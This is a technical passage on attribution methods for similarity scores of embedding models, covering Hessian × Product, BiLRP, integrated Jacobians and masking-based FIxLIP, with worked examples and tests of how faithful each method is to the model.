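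This limitation affects real models. In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) gave CLIP collages of four pictures with a text that named all four objects. They measured how well attribution methods connected each word with the right picture, on a scale where a random method scores 0.25. Methods that rate single features scored 0.28 to 0.37, while methods that rate pairs scored 0.81 to 0.92.

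A heatmap is enough when only one of the inputs can change. *Improving Neural Retrieval with Attribution-Guided Query Rewriting* (2026) describes a search system that rewrites unclear queries. The system computes a heatmap over the query's words for each of the top-ranked documents and averages them. Words with a low or negative average become candidates for rewriting. The system can't edit the documents, so it doesn't need to identify which word in a document a query word matched.

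### The linear case

The simplest encoder multiplies the input by a table of weights, $F(x) = Wx$. Eberle and colleagues start from this case because the score then splits into feature pairs exactly. Let $W_{:,i}$ be column $i$ of $W$, which is the embedding that feature $i$ would have if it were present alone at strength 1. An input's embedding is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The dot product of two such sums is

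$$s(x,x') = \Big(\sum_i x_i W_{:,i}\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_{i'} x'_{i'} W_{:,i'}\Big) = \sum_{i,i'} \big(W_{:,i}\cdot W_{:,i'}\big)\, x_i\, x'_{i'}$$

The contribution of the pair $(i,i')$ is therefore the dot product of the two columns, multiplied by the strengths of the two features. It is large when both features are strong and the encoder gives them similar embeddings.

For example, suppose that an encoder receives three features, truck, logo and tree, and has the weights

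$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first photograph is $x = (1, 1, 0)$, with a truck and a logo but no tree. The second is $x' = (0.5, 1, 1)$, with a fainter truck, a logo and a tree. Their embeddings are $(1, 2)$ and $(0.5, 3)$, and the score is 6.5. It splits up as follows:

| | Truck in $x'$ | Logo in $x'$ | Tree in $x'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck in $x$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
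| Logo in $x$ | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Tree in $x$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trucks account for only 0.5 of the 6.5. Most of the rest comes from the two logos, and 2 comes from the logo in $x$ paired with the tree in $x'$, because the encoder represents logos and trees with the same coordinate. A heatmap over $x'$ would also give the tree a 2, but it wouldn't show that the tree had matched the logo in $x$, which contains no tree.

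The cosine of the two embeddings is 0.96. Removing the logo from $x$ lowers it to 0.16, even though both photographs still show a truck. The match is correct, but the high score depends mostly on the logo.

Dividing every entry in the table by the product of the two embeddings' lengths, here about 6.80, splits the cosine instead of the dot product. The trucks then contribute 0.07. Removing the logo would leave a cosine of 0.16, not 0.07, because it also shortens the embedding of $x$ from 2.24 to 1. A contribution to a cosine therefore describes how the existing score arose and is only a rough guide to what an edit would do.

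### Hessian × Product

A deep encoder has no single table of weights, since the effect of one feature depends on the others. Eberle and colleagues first consider encoders for which multiplying the input by a positive number $t$ multiplies the embedding by $t$ as well:

$$F(tx) = t\,F(x)$$

This holds for networks made of linear layers and ReLUs (functions that replace negative numbers with zero), provided that the layers add no constants, known as biases. Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ and setting $t = 1$ gives, for each coordinate $m$ of the embedding,

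$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial F_m(x)}{\partial x_i} = F_m(x)$$

Multiplying each feature by its derivative thus splits the coordinate among the features. Doing the same for the other input, multiplying the two splits and adding up over all $h$ coordinates of the embedding gives a contribution for every feature pair:

$$R_{ii'} = x_i\, x'_{i'} \sum_{m=1}^{h} \frac{\partial F_m(x)}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial F_m(x')}{\partial x'_{i'}}$$

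The sum on the right is the second derivative of the score with respect to $x_i$ and $x'_{i'}$. A table of second derivatives is called a Hessian, so the method is called Hessian × Product. A linear encoder's first derivatives are the entries of $W$, so the formula gives the same table as before.

This method is limited because a derivative only describes how the encoder responds to tiny changes around one input. In a deep network, derivatives become larger and more erratic with each added layer, and Hessian × Product multiplies two sets of them. It can produce large positive and negative contributions that cancel out in the total, which makes the table hard to interpret even though it adds up to the right score.

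### BiLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoids relying on raw derivatives by working backward from the output one layer at a time. The output's relevance is its value. Each neuron (one number in a layer's activations) passes its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to how much each contributed. BiLRP, which Eberle and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this for pairs of neurons, one from each input.

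At the top, each coordinate of one embedding forms a pair with the same coordinate of the other. The pair's relevance is the product of the two numbers, so all the relevance together equals the dot product. BiLRP then passes relevance from the neuron pairs $(k,k')$ of one layer to the pairs $(j,j')$ of the layer below:

$$R_{jj'} = \sum_{k,k'} \frac{a_j\, a_{j'}\, \rho(w_{jk})\, \rho(w_{j'k'})}{\sum_{j,j'} a_j\, a_{j'}\, \rho(w_{jk})\, \rho(w_{j'k'})}\, R_{kk'}, \qquad \rho(w) = w + \gamma \max(0,w)$$

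Here $a_j$ is a neuron's activation and $w_{jk}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $k$ in the layer above. A pair receives relevance only if both its neurons are active and feed a relevant pair. The fractions for each pair $(k,k')$ add up to one, so total relevance stays the same between layers, a property called conservation. In a ReLU network without biases, the contributions of all feature pairs add up exactly to the score.

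The constant $\gamma$ controls how much positive connections count. Suppose a neuron with an activation of 1 receives 3 from one neuron and −2 from another. With $\gamma = 0$, a relevance of 1 splits into 3 and −2. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the 3 counts as 4.5, and the split becomes 1.8 and −0.8. As $\gamma$ grows, the split approaches 1 and 0. A positive $\gamma$ therefore dampens the cancellation that makes Hessian × Product noisy. With $\gamma = 0$, the two methods are identical.

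A very large $\gamma$ would also suppress genuine evidence that two inputs differ. For VGG-16, an image classification network, Eberle and colleagues lowered $\gamma$ in steps from 0.5 in the early layers to 0 in the last. In a small test with a known correct answer, the best $\gamma$ was also small but not zero.

Applying the rule directly would be impractical, because a layer with 100,000 neurons has 10 billion pairs. Fortunately, the fraction is a product of one part that depends only on the first input and another that depends only on the second. BiLRP can therefore run ordinary LRP separately on each input, once for every coordinate of the embedding, and combine the results at the end:

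$$\text{BiLRP}(x,x') = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \text{LRP}(F_m, x) \otimes \text{LRP}(F_m, x')$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in the first list by every number in the second. In the truck example, LRP on the first coordinate assigns 1 to the truck in $x$ and 0.5 to the truck in $x'$, so their product is 0.5. On the second coordinate, it assigns 2 to the logo in $x$, 2 to the logo in $x'$, and 1 to the tree in $x'$. The products are 4 for the two logos and 2 for the logo and the tree, as in the table.

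This factored form needs $2h$ backward passes for a pair, one per coordinate for each input. The LRP runs for one input don't depend on the other, so saving their results avoids repeating them when examining many pairs. A hundred images form 4,950 pairs but need only $100h$ backward passes.

Even this method needs too many backward passes when an embedding has many coordinates. For 128 × 128 pixel images, the VGG-16 layer that Eberle and colleagues studied produces 8,192 numbers, so each pair would need 16,384 passes. They added a layer that randomly projects these numbers onto 100 dimensions, which reduced the total to 200 passes, and found the explanations detailed enough.

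When the embeddings are randomly projected, BiLRP explains the score after projection. If the random weights follow a normal distribution, projecting two embeddings of length 1 onto 100 dimensions typically changes their dot product by 0.10 to 0.14. Computing a pair's score before and after projection shows whether the difference matters.

The results also need condensing, since two images of that size have 268 million pixel pairs. Adding up the contributions within squares of 8 × 8 pixels leaves 65,536 pairs of squares and doesn't change the total. Doing this addition separately for each input before combining the LRP runs saves a great deal of memory.

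### Changes for transformers

Most current encoders are transformers, and two of their operations break conservation. One is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a token's vector and divides by the standard deviation. Doubling the vector doesn't change the result. By the same argument as above, but with $F(tx) = F(x)$, the products of features and derivatives add up to zero, so the relevance vanishes.

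Attention multiplies each token's vector by a weight and sums the results, and the weights also depend on the tokens. For a product $ab$, multiplying each factor by its derivative gives $ab$ each time, for a total of $2ab$, so relevance can double.

In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) treat the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants during the backward pass. For GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, they distribute relevance in proportion to the activations. Elsewhere they use the rule with $\gamma = 0$. These changes don't affect the score because the forward pass stays the same. Relevance is still not perfectly conserved because biases absorb some of it.

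Treating attention weights as constants gives a token credit for the content it passes on, but not for its effect on those weights. If the word "not" influenced an embedding only by changing what the other words attend to, its contribution would be zero.

A method called AttnLRP passes some relevance back through the attention weights instead of treating them as constants, but this doesn't always work better. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) applied both approaches to an image encoder from the DINOv3 family and found that relevance was conserved substantially better with constant weights. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) points out that the usual rules also don't pass relevance to positional encodings, the numbers that mark each token's place in the input. On images, relevance from these encodings alone performed about as well as AttnLRP and covered whole objects instead of a few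 selected patches.

Newer image encoders add operations such as merging neighbouring patches between layers. If the software has no rule for an operation, it uses raw derivatives instead. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found that in five such encoders the relevance either dropped to zero deep in the network or grew to several times the correct total. The heatmaps still highlighted plausible objects, so the fault could not be seen from the heatmaps alone.

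They solve this by breaking the operations into four types (linear maps, products, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements) and giving each type a rule that conserves relevance. The method also works for CLIP's similarity score, although some architectures, such as MobileViT, would need an additional rule. In any case, it is worth comparing the sum of the contributions with the score before interpreting the contributions.

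### Integrated Jacobians

Integrated Jacobians instead handle unreliable derivatives by averaging them along a path from a neutral reference input to the actual input. Suppose an encoder has a single feature $x$ and the output $F(x) = \min(x, 1)$, which stops growing at 1. At $x = 2$ the derivative is 0, so multiplying it by the feature would give the feature a contribution of 0. But the average derivative between the reference input 0 and 2 is 0.5, and multiplying that by 2 gives the correct output of 1.

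Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, applied this idea to pairs of texts. As references $r$ and $r'$ they used sequences of padding tokens, the filler that brings texts to the same length. The derivation starts from

$$D = s(x,x') - s(r,x') - s(x,r') + s(r,r')$$

This is the part of the score that depends on both actual inputs together. It excludes any similarity that either input would have with a neutral one. A difference between two values of a function equals the integral of its derivative, and applying this to both inputs gives

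$$D = \sum_{i,i'} \int_{r}^{x}\!\int_{r'}^{x'} \frac{\partial^2 s(y,y')}{\partial y_i\,\partial y'_{i'}}\; dy'_{i'}\, dy_i$$

The score is a dot product of two embeddings that the encoder computes separately, so the double integral becomes a product of two single ones for each coordinate $m$. Each follows a straight line from the reference to the input:

$$J_{mi} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_m\big(r + \alpha(x - r)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial F_m\big(r + \tfrac{n}{N}(x - r)\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

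A table with the derivatives of every embedding coordinate with respect to every input feature is called a Jacobian, and $J$ is its average over $N$ points on the line. With $J'$ as the corresponding table for the other input, the contribution of a feature pair is

$$A_{ii'} = (x_i - r_i)\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{h} J_{mi}\, J'_{mi'}\Big)(x'_{i'} - r'_{i'})$$

This resembles Hessian × Product, but it averages the derivatives and uses differences from the reference instead of the features. The contributions add up to $D$, apart from the error from using a limited number of points. Since each token is a vector of many numbers, users normally sum the contributions for each pair of tokens to get a single number.

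For $D$ to equal the score, the three terms that contain a reference must be zero. In the 2023 version, Möller and colleagues ensured this by subtracting the reference's embedding from every embedding, which makes the reference a zero vector. Cosine similarity is undefined for a zero vector, so they also replaced it with the dot product. They then had to fine-tune the model to work with these changes.

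The adjustments made the model slightly worse. Möller and colleagues' best adjusted model had a correlation of 85.9 with human ratings on the STS Benchmark, compared with 87.6 for a version trained without the adjustments. A bigger drawback for diagnosis is that the explanation applies to the adjusted model, not the one already in use. The fine-tuning also used human similarity ratings, which people who need this kind of diagnosis often don't have.

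### Integrated Jacobians without retraining

A year later, the same researchers largely removed these obstacles in *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2024). They noticed that the calculation never uses the reference point itself. The first of the $N$ points lies a small step away from that reference point, so the encoder never normalises a zero vector and the model can keep cosine similarity. This still requires fine-tuning, but the loss in correlation shrinks to 0.3 points compared with an unadjusted model with the same training.

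They also proposed an approximation that needs no fine-tuning. It leaves the embeddings unchanged and relies on padding having little similarity to real sentences. The two terms that compare an input with a reference are then close to 0, and the term that compares the two references is close to 1 because both consist of padding. The contributions therefore add up to approximately the score plus 1.

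In one of the paper's examples, the score is 0.703, the sentences have similarities of 0.030 and 0.051 to the padding, and the references have a similarity of 0.987. The contributions add up to 0.703 − 0.030 − 0.051 + 0.987, or 1.609. The score makes up less than half of this total, and we cannot tell how the excess is spread over the token pairs. In the paper's tests, the approximation agreed best with the exact version for sentence pairs with high scores, which are also the pairs that matter when searching for false matches.

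Users can check the assumption for each pair by computing the three extra similarities. On the STS Benchmark, 85.8% of the similarities between sentences and padding were within 0.1 of zero. They may not be so close to zero for an encoder such as E5-large, in which even unrelated sentences have a cosine of about 0.7. The contributions would then still add up to $D$, but $D$ could differ greatly from the score.

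*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to models with different encoders for the two inputs. For CLIP, the references are a black image and a sequence of padding tokens. The method produces a three-dimensional table with a number for every combination of a word and an image patch. Adding up the numbers for a phrase gives a heatmap of the image, and adding up the numbers for an image region gives a heatmap of the caption. The method can also explain the similarity between two images or two texts by using the same encoder for both.

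The choice of reference can hide a fault. Each contribution includes the factor $x_i - r_i$, so a feature that is identical to the reference gets a contribution of zero. If the reference is a black image, for example, the pixels of a black logo would contribute zero. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* avoids a similar problem with LRP by using each image's average colour as the reference.

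Integrated Jacobians require more computation than BiLRP because they need derivatives at $N$ points. Software can process these points as a batch, which keeps the number of backward passes at $2h$, but each pass then takes $N$ times as much computation. For an encoder with 768 dimensions and $N = 50$, the total is equivalent to 76,800 single-point passes.

The number of points needed depends on the model and the layer. In one of the 2023 models, 50 points were enough to attribute the score to the layer 9 activations with an average error of 0.005. Layer 7 needed 1,000 points, and for earlier layers the error had not settled even with 2,500. In a model based on RoBERTa, the error had begun to settle for every layer by 2,500 points. Stopping at a later layer reduces computation, but each token's vector there already contains information from other tokens, so a contribution no longer belongs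 to one word alone.

The approximate method is available in XPLAINSIM, a Python package for explaining text similarity (Opitz, Michail and colleagues, 2026, *Similar, but why?*). A few lines of code load an embedding model and produce the table of token pairs for two sentences. Of the package's two other modules, one trains an embedding whose parts stand for chosen aspects of meaning, such as the people and places mentioned. The other compares graphs of the sentences' meaning and doesn't explain an existing embedding.

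XPLAINSIM can also simplify the tables, which are often too uniform to read easily. Its MaxAlign option keeps a pair only if each token is the other's strongest partner. FlowAlign optimizes the overall matching between the two sentences and usually keeps more pairs. Both options discard the sizes of the contributions. If one repeated word accounts for most of a score, its pair will look like any other, so the original numbers are more useful for finding faults.

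### Masking inputs when only an interface is available

All the methods above need access to the model's internals, but companies often offer embedding models only through an interface that accepts an input and returns an embedding or a score. In that case, one can mask parts of the inputs and see how the score changes.

Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019), in *Why do These Match?*, tested this approach on image similarity. They compared masking one image with masking both, and described a problem with masking both. Suppose a model gives two garments a high similarity score if both have a special button or neither does. Hiding the button in one image lowers the score, but hiding it in both raises it again. Averaging over these cases would make the button look less important than it is.

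The conflicting results are informative if kept separate. In the truck example, the score is 6.5 with both logos visible, 0.5 without the logo in $x$, 2.5 without the logo in $x'$, and 0.5 without either. Combining these scores as in $D$ gives 6.5 − 0.5 − 2.5 + 0.5 = 4, exactly the contribution of the two logos. Four scores are therefore enough to measure the contribution of one feature pair in a linear model, without inspecting the model's internals.

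In a deep model, the result also depends on what else is visible, so one has to average over many different masks. Baniecki and colleagues do this with a method called FIxLIP. It hides random parts of an image and its caption, records the similarity each time, and looks for the numbers $e$ that best reproduce these similarities:

$$s(M) \approx e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{\{i,j\}}$$

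$M$ is the set of visible features from both inputs, $e_i$ is the effect of feature $i$, and $e_{\{i,j\}}$ is the additional effect of having both $i$ and $j$ visible. Game theorists call these pair effects weighted Banzhaf interactions. Unlike BiLRP and integrated Jacobians, FIxLIP also includes pairs within the same input, such as two words of the caption.

Each feature stays visible with probability $p$. At $p = 0.5$ every possible mask is equally likely. A higher value keeps more of the input visible, which is useful because a picture with most of its patches missing is unlike the model's training data, and the model's output for it may be meaningless. Baniecki and colleagues found that $p = 0.7$ gave better explanations of lightly masked inputs, while $p = 0.3$ was better for heavily masked ones.

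Masking requires fewer model runs than there are pairs to score, because the model encodes the two inputs separately. With 1,000 masks for the image and 1,000 for the caption, the model computes 2,000 embeddings, which can be combined into a million pairs. Because these pairs share masks, their scores carry less information than a million independent scores would. Even so, this approach reduced the model's computing time by a factor of about 20 and the total time by a factor of about 5. If an interface returns only scores, this saving is lost because each pair needs its own call, so 50 masks on each side require 2,500 calls.

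The number of pairs remains a problem. An image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens together have 25,425 pairs of features. Baniecki and colleagues suggest keeping only the 5,880 pairs that combine a patch with a token, or only the pairs among the 72 features with the largest individual effects.

Grouping features also helps. Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing*, worked with a medical version of CLIP that can split "saddle embolus", a type of blood clot, into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". Hiding one of these fragments produces nonsense, so they used a grammar parser to hide whole phrases. For long captions, this reduced more than 70 features to fewer than 15, and more than 2,415 pairs to fewer than 105, so the same 50,000 masked inputs gave much more stable estimates. But grouping obscures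 differences between the features in a group. If "not" is grouped with its verb, the result can't show whether the model ignores the negation.

### Choosing a method

If an encoder averages its token vectors, there is an even simpler method to try first. The dot product of two averages is the average of the dot products between all token pairs, so the last layer's vectors give each pair's exact contribution to the score without any backward passes. However, these vectors have already absorbed a lot of context, and Opitz and colleagues warn in their survey that a match between two of them is not necessarily a match between the words at those positions.

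| Method | Access needed | Work for one pair | What the contributions add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot products of token vectors | Last layer's token vectors | No backward passes | The dot product, if the encoder averages its tokens |
| Hessian × Product | Derivatives | $2h$ backward passes | The score, for ReLU networks without biases |
| BiLRP | The network's layers, with a rule for each type | $2h$ backward passes | The score, apart from what biases absorb |
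| Exact integrated Jacobians | Permission and data to retrain | $2h$ backward passes, each over $N$ points | The retrained model's score |
| Approximate integrated Jacobians | Derivatives | The same as the exact version | About the score plus 1 for two texts |
| FIxLIP | Embeddings or scores for masked inputs | Hundreds or thousands of masked inputs | Approximately the score, including effects of single features |

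BiLRP is usually the best choice when you have full access to a model with a common architecture, especially if you are examining many pairs. It needs much less computation than integrated Jacobians and is less noisy than Hessian × Product. If the contributions sum to something far from the score, a layer probably lacks a suitable rule. Integrated Jacobians are then a good alternative, since they work for any differentiable encoder. They may also be the better first choice for a few pairs of short texts, because XPLAINSIM saves you from writing rules.

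The exact version of integrated Jacobians mainly suits someone who already plans to train a new model and wants its scores to be explainable. Retraining an existing model just to diagnose it risks changing the fault. For a model accessible only through an interface, masking is the only option in the table that is always available. A sensible approach is to mask about a dozen large regions or phrases first, then divide only those with a strong effect.

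Opitz and colleagues advise against treating any one of these methods as the true explanation and suggest using several as separate pieces of evidence. Two methods based on derivatives may share a weakness, so it makes sense to combine one of them with masking. If BiLRP attributes a match to a logo but hiding the logo barely changes the score, at least one of the two results is misleading.

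## Checking that an attribution is true to the model

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model computes. An unfaithful one can still look sensible, since people readily accept a heatmap that marks the object they expected. Opitz and colleagues conclude that no current method guarantees a faithful explanation of similarity. Anyone using an attribution to diagnose a fault therefore has to check it, starting with simple arithmetic.

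### Adding up the contributions

The contributions of all feature pairs should add up to the score. BiLRP guarantees this only for networks without biases, and most real networks have them. Suppose a neuron receives 3 from the layer below and adds a bias of 1, for an activation of 4. A quarter of that activation comes from the bias, not from any word or pixel. If the method leaves that quarter unassigned, the total comes out too low. If the method spreads it over the neuron's inputs, the total is right, but the inputs get credit for something they didn't contribute. A negative bias has the opposite effect.

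These losses multiply when a method combines two inputs. If each input keeps 90% of its relevance in every coordinate of the embedding, the table of pairs adds up to only 81% of the score.

A wrong total can also mean that the software lacks a suitable rule for some layer. Vasileiou and Eberle separated the two causes by setting all the biases in a sentence encoder to zero. On 300 samples from the STS Benchmark, BiLRP's totals were proportional to the correct values before this change and equal to them after it. Hessian × Product's totals were unrelated to the correct values. Setting the biases to zero creates a different model, so this method tests the software but doesn't explain the original encoder.

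The total from integrated Jacobians can be wrong because the path has a limited number of points. In Möller and colleagues' 2023 sentence model, the average error at layer 9 with 50 points was 0.005, with an equally large standard deviation, so the error for a particular pair of sentences can be well above the average. Users can easily compute the error for each pair and add points until it is small compared with the contributions they want to interpret. For the version that needs no retraining, the correct total is $D$ (the score adjusted for the three similarities that involve a reference), not the score itself.

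A correct total is still weak evidence that an attribution is true to the model. Two sentences of 20 tokens have 400 token pairs, and the sum check places a single condition on those 400 numbers. In the example with the trucks and logos, giving each of the nine feature pairs 0.72 would also produce the score of 6.5, apart from rounding, but would hide the logo completely. Adding 10 to one pair and subtracting 10 from another wouldn't change the total either. BiLRP and Hessian × Product can have the same total but divide it very differently among the pairs.

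BiLRP allows a somewhat stricter check, because the relevance scores from each of its LRP runs should add up to one coordinate of the embedding. For a 768-dimensional encoder, this gives 768 conditions per input, which will expose errors that cancel in the final score. But each coordinate's value can still be divided among 20 tokens in countless ways.

### Comparing the attribution with a planted answer

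For most encoders, nobody knows the correct attribution, so researchers train a network on an artificial task in which they know which feature pairs matter.

Eberle and colleagues used pairs of random six-digit sequences, with the number of matches between their digits as the similarity score. They represented each digit by ten numbers and made the representations of different digits overlap to keep the task from being too easy. A small network with two hidden layers and a 50-dimensional embedding learned to reproduce the count with a mean squared error of 0.001, or a typical error of about 0.03. The correct attribution is a six-by-six table that marks the matching digits. They measured how well each attribution agreed with it by treating both tables as vectors and computing the cosine between them.

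One of their baselines multiplied the features of the two inputs and squared the result without using the network, so it didn't distinguish matching digits from others. Hessian × Product came much closer to the correct table but added spurious negative contributions. BiLRP greatly reduced these with its constant $\gamma$ set to 0.09. The researchers could check the results of different values of $\gamma$ against the correct table, but someone examining a real encoder can't, and may choose a worse value.

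Vasileiou and Eberle designed a similar test for text. They fine-tuned BERT, a widely used language model, to predict how many nouns and proper nouns two sentences share. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true counts on new sentences. The correct attribution consists of the pairs of identical nouns. Vasileiou and Eberle measured the following average agreement with it:

| Method | Average cosine with the correct attribution |
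|---|---|
| BiLRP | 0.81 |
| Dot products of token embeddings | 0.67 |
| Hessian × Product | 0.62 |

The token embeddings mostly connected identical words, whether or not they were nouns. Their score of 0.67 shows how lenient the measure is. Suppose two sentences share five words, two of which are nouns. A method that marks all five matches equally has a cosine of $\sqrt{2/5}$, or about 0.63, with the correct table, even though it does not reflect the rule the model learned. Hessian × Product was more selective about nouns but assigned many negative contributions, and its tables became hard to read when the sentences shared many words.

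Success on a planted task doesn't prove that a method will work on another encoder. The network trained on the task may also not follow the planted rule exactly. On new sentences, the noun counter's mean squared error was 0.87, so it was typically off by almost one noun. Some of the disagreement between BiLRP and the "correct" table may therefore come from the model's errors. Even a network that always gives the right count could compute it indirectly.

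The tasks are also much simpler than judging similarity in general, as Vasileiou and Eberle acknowledge. Matching identical nouns doesn't require understanding negation or who did what to whom, so a method that finds shared nouns could still miss the effect of "not". A planted task is most useful when it resembles the suspected fault and is run on the same architecture as the encoder in question.

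### Keeping or removing the top-ranked features

Perturbation tests the attribution on the actual encoder. One version removes the features with the largest contributions first and measures how quickly the output changes. The other starts from an empty or blurred input and adds the features back in the same order. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 reporting checklist, calls the second result an insertion curve. If the attribution is faithful, the first few features added should restore much of the original output.

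Vasileiou and Eberle used insertion for pairs of sentences. They added up each token's contributions over all the tokens of the other sentence, which gave a ranking. For the BERT-based encoders, they then replaced the whole sentence with mask tokens, restored 4% of the real tokens at a time, and measured the distance between the resulting embedding and the original one. The area under this curve is smaller when the distance falls quickly. The results for the 1,379 test pairs of the STS Benchmark were:

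| Encoder | Random order | Token embeddings | Hessian × Product | BiLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10.28 | 10.86 | 10.97 | 7.80 |
| mBERT (multilingual) | 6.16 | 5.98 | 5.82 | 4.92 |
| SBERT (trained for similarity) | 17.19 | 16.94 | 17.20 | 14.52 |
| SGPT (based on a GPT-style model) | 24.41 | 23.65 | 23.22 | 22.70 |

Only numbers in the same row are comparable, because distances are larger in some embedding spaces than in others. BiLRP was best for every encoder, though its advantage over a random order was 24% for BERT but only 7% for SGPT. Hessian × Product was no better than a random order for BERT and SBERT. The pattern was the same on 100 pairs of biomedical sentences.

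This test has two gaps when the aim is to explain a match. First, it ranks single tokens, so it can't show whether the method paired them correctly, and a heatmap over one input has the same limitation. Testing a feature pair requires masking its two features separately and together, as in the truck example. Second, the test measures how far the embedding moves, but a diagnosis has to explain the similarity score. A token can move the embedding a long way without much changing its similarity to the other sentence.

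Meijer and Bos (2025), in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, measured the distance between the two items instead. Their method hides random parts of one image and compares the masks that bring it closest to a second item with those that push it furthest away. They tested it on one photograph of a bee and one of a fly. Removing the pixels it had marked as least fly-like moved the bee much closer to the fly, as it should. Removing the most fly-like pixels had about as much effect as removing random ones, which they say is because the model was already confident that the picture showed a bee. The test therefore supported only half of the heatmap, and only for one pair of images.

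As with masking, the altered inputs may also be too unlike the training data. If a brown patch covers the bee's wings, the embedding may move because of the patch rather than the missing wings. BERT was trained on mask tokens, but in sentences where most words were visible. The choice of filler also affects the result. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, replaced image patches with a blurred copy, which removes texture but preserves colour. They concede that the altered images are still partly implausible and that a different replacement would give different measurements.

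Another response, known as remove-and-retrain, is to remove the top-ranked features from the training data and train a new model, so that the altered inputs are no longer unfamiliar. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) applied this test to image classifiers. If the removed pixels were important, the new classifiers should be much less accurate. But this measures whether the pixels were useful for the task, not whether the original model relied on them. A new encoder trained on images without logos could learn to use the truck instead, so its performance would be weak evidence about the old encoder's dependence on logos. Retraining an embedding model also takes a lot of compute, and without similarity labels it is unclear what to measure afterwards.

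It is more practical to repeat the perturbation with two or three fillers, such as a blur, the image's average colour and a patch from another image, and to remove the same number of random features each time for comparison. If removing the top-ranked features has a much larger effect than removing random ones with every filler, the effect probably isn't due to the altered input looking strange.

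### Randomising the model's weights

A method can also produce a plausible heatmap without depending on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces pictures that closely resemble some heatmaps. They proposed replacing the model's learned weights with random ones and computing the heatmap again. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the model learned.

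The first test randomised the weights of image classifiers, both from the output layer down to the input and one layer at a time. Heatmaps made from plain derivatives changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed the same. In a second test, on models trained with shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

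The results for integrated gradients, the single-input counterpart of integrated Jacobians, were less clear. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks of the network, the outline of a bird was still visible and the ranking of pixels by absolute value was similar. But the signs were scrambled, and the rank correlation of the signed values with the original heatmap fell to about zero almost immediately. The outline survives because the method multiplies derivatives by the input, which carries the input's structure into the heatmap.

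Hessian × Product and integrated Jacobians can seriously mislead when diagnosing embeddings, because they multiply by the features of both inputs. For example, if two dark X-rays have white writing, black pixels have a value of zero and the reference is a black image, the black pixels contribute nothing whatever the weights. The writing therefore stands out even if the network is random, so its standing out doesn't on its own show that the encoder relies on it. The writing's contributions should also be much larger or more consistently positive than they are with random weights.

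The test was influential, and researchers soon disputed what it measures. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) showed that LRP heatmaps pass after a small change, which removes pixels that favour other classes more. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. Both plain derivatives and Guided Backpropagation passed on images designed so that one object determined the label and another was irrelevant.

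The most thorough criticism of the randomisation test came from Binder and colleagues, several of whom had developed LRP, a method that scores poorly on it. They noticed that LRP and Guided Backpropagation beat plain derivatives in tests that perturb the input, but rank below them on the randomisation test. The first of the two reasons they give is that noise scores well on the randomisation test. Two heatmaps of pure noise have almost nothing in common, so a method that returned random numbers would get an excellent score.

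The other reason is that randomising the upper layers doesn't erase what the lower layers have learned. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no layer above them can, and a faithful heatmap will leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for the case where one group of neurons is at least $K$ times as active as another. For two groups of equal size and $K = 10$, it gives about a 3% chance that, with random weights, the more active group's contribution to a neuron is positive but no larger than the other group's. In networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, randomising that layer may barely change the output, in which case a faithful explanation should barely change either.

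Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should depend on the model's weights, but they advise using the test only to check whether the weights have any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, and their interest in LRP doesn't weaken the evidence, since anyone can confirm that noise scores well on the test.

Even a yes-or-no verdict can depend on how the heatmaps are compared. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), a variant of LRP looked almost insensitive to random weights in the last three layers of VGG-16 when the researchers compared pixel rankings (a correlation of about 1.00) or the directions of edges (0.99). A third measure, which compares local patterns of brightness, gave only 0.45 to 0.56. This is the measure Binder and colleagues criticised most for rewarding noise, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits it for that reason.

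*qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports the opposite disagreement for a medical image classifier. After full randomisation, the heatmap still had a cosine of 0.963 with the original, which looks like a clear failure. But the correlation between the rankings was negative, and the two heatmaps shared only 10.9% of their top tenth of patches, about what chance would give. The cosine is misleading because all the values in these heatmaps are positive. Two unrelated heatmaps with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ have an expected cosine of roughly

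$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}$$

which is 0.96 if the standard deviation is a fifth of the mean.

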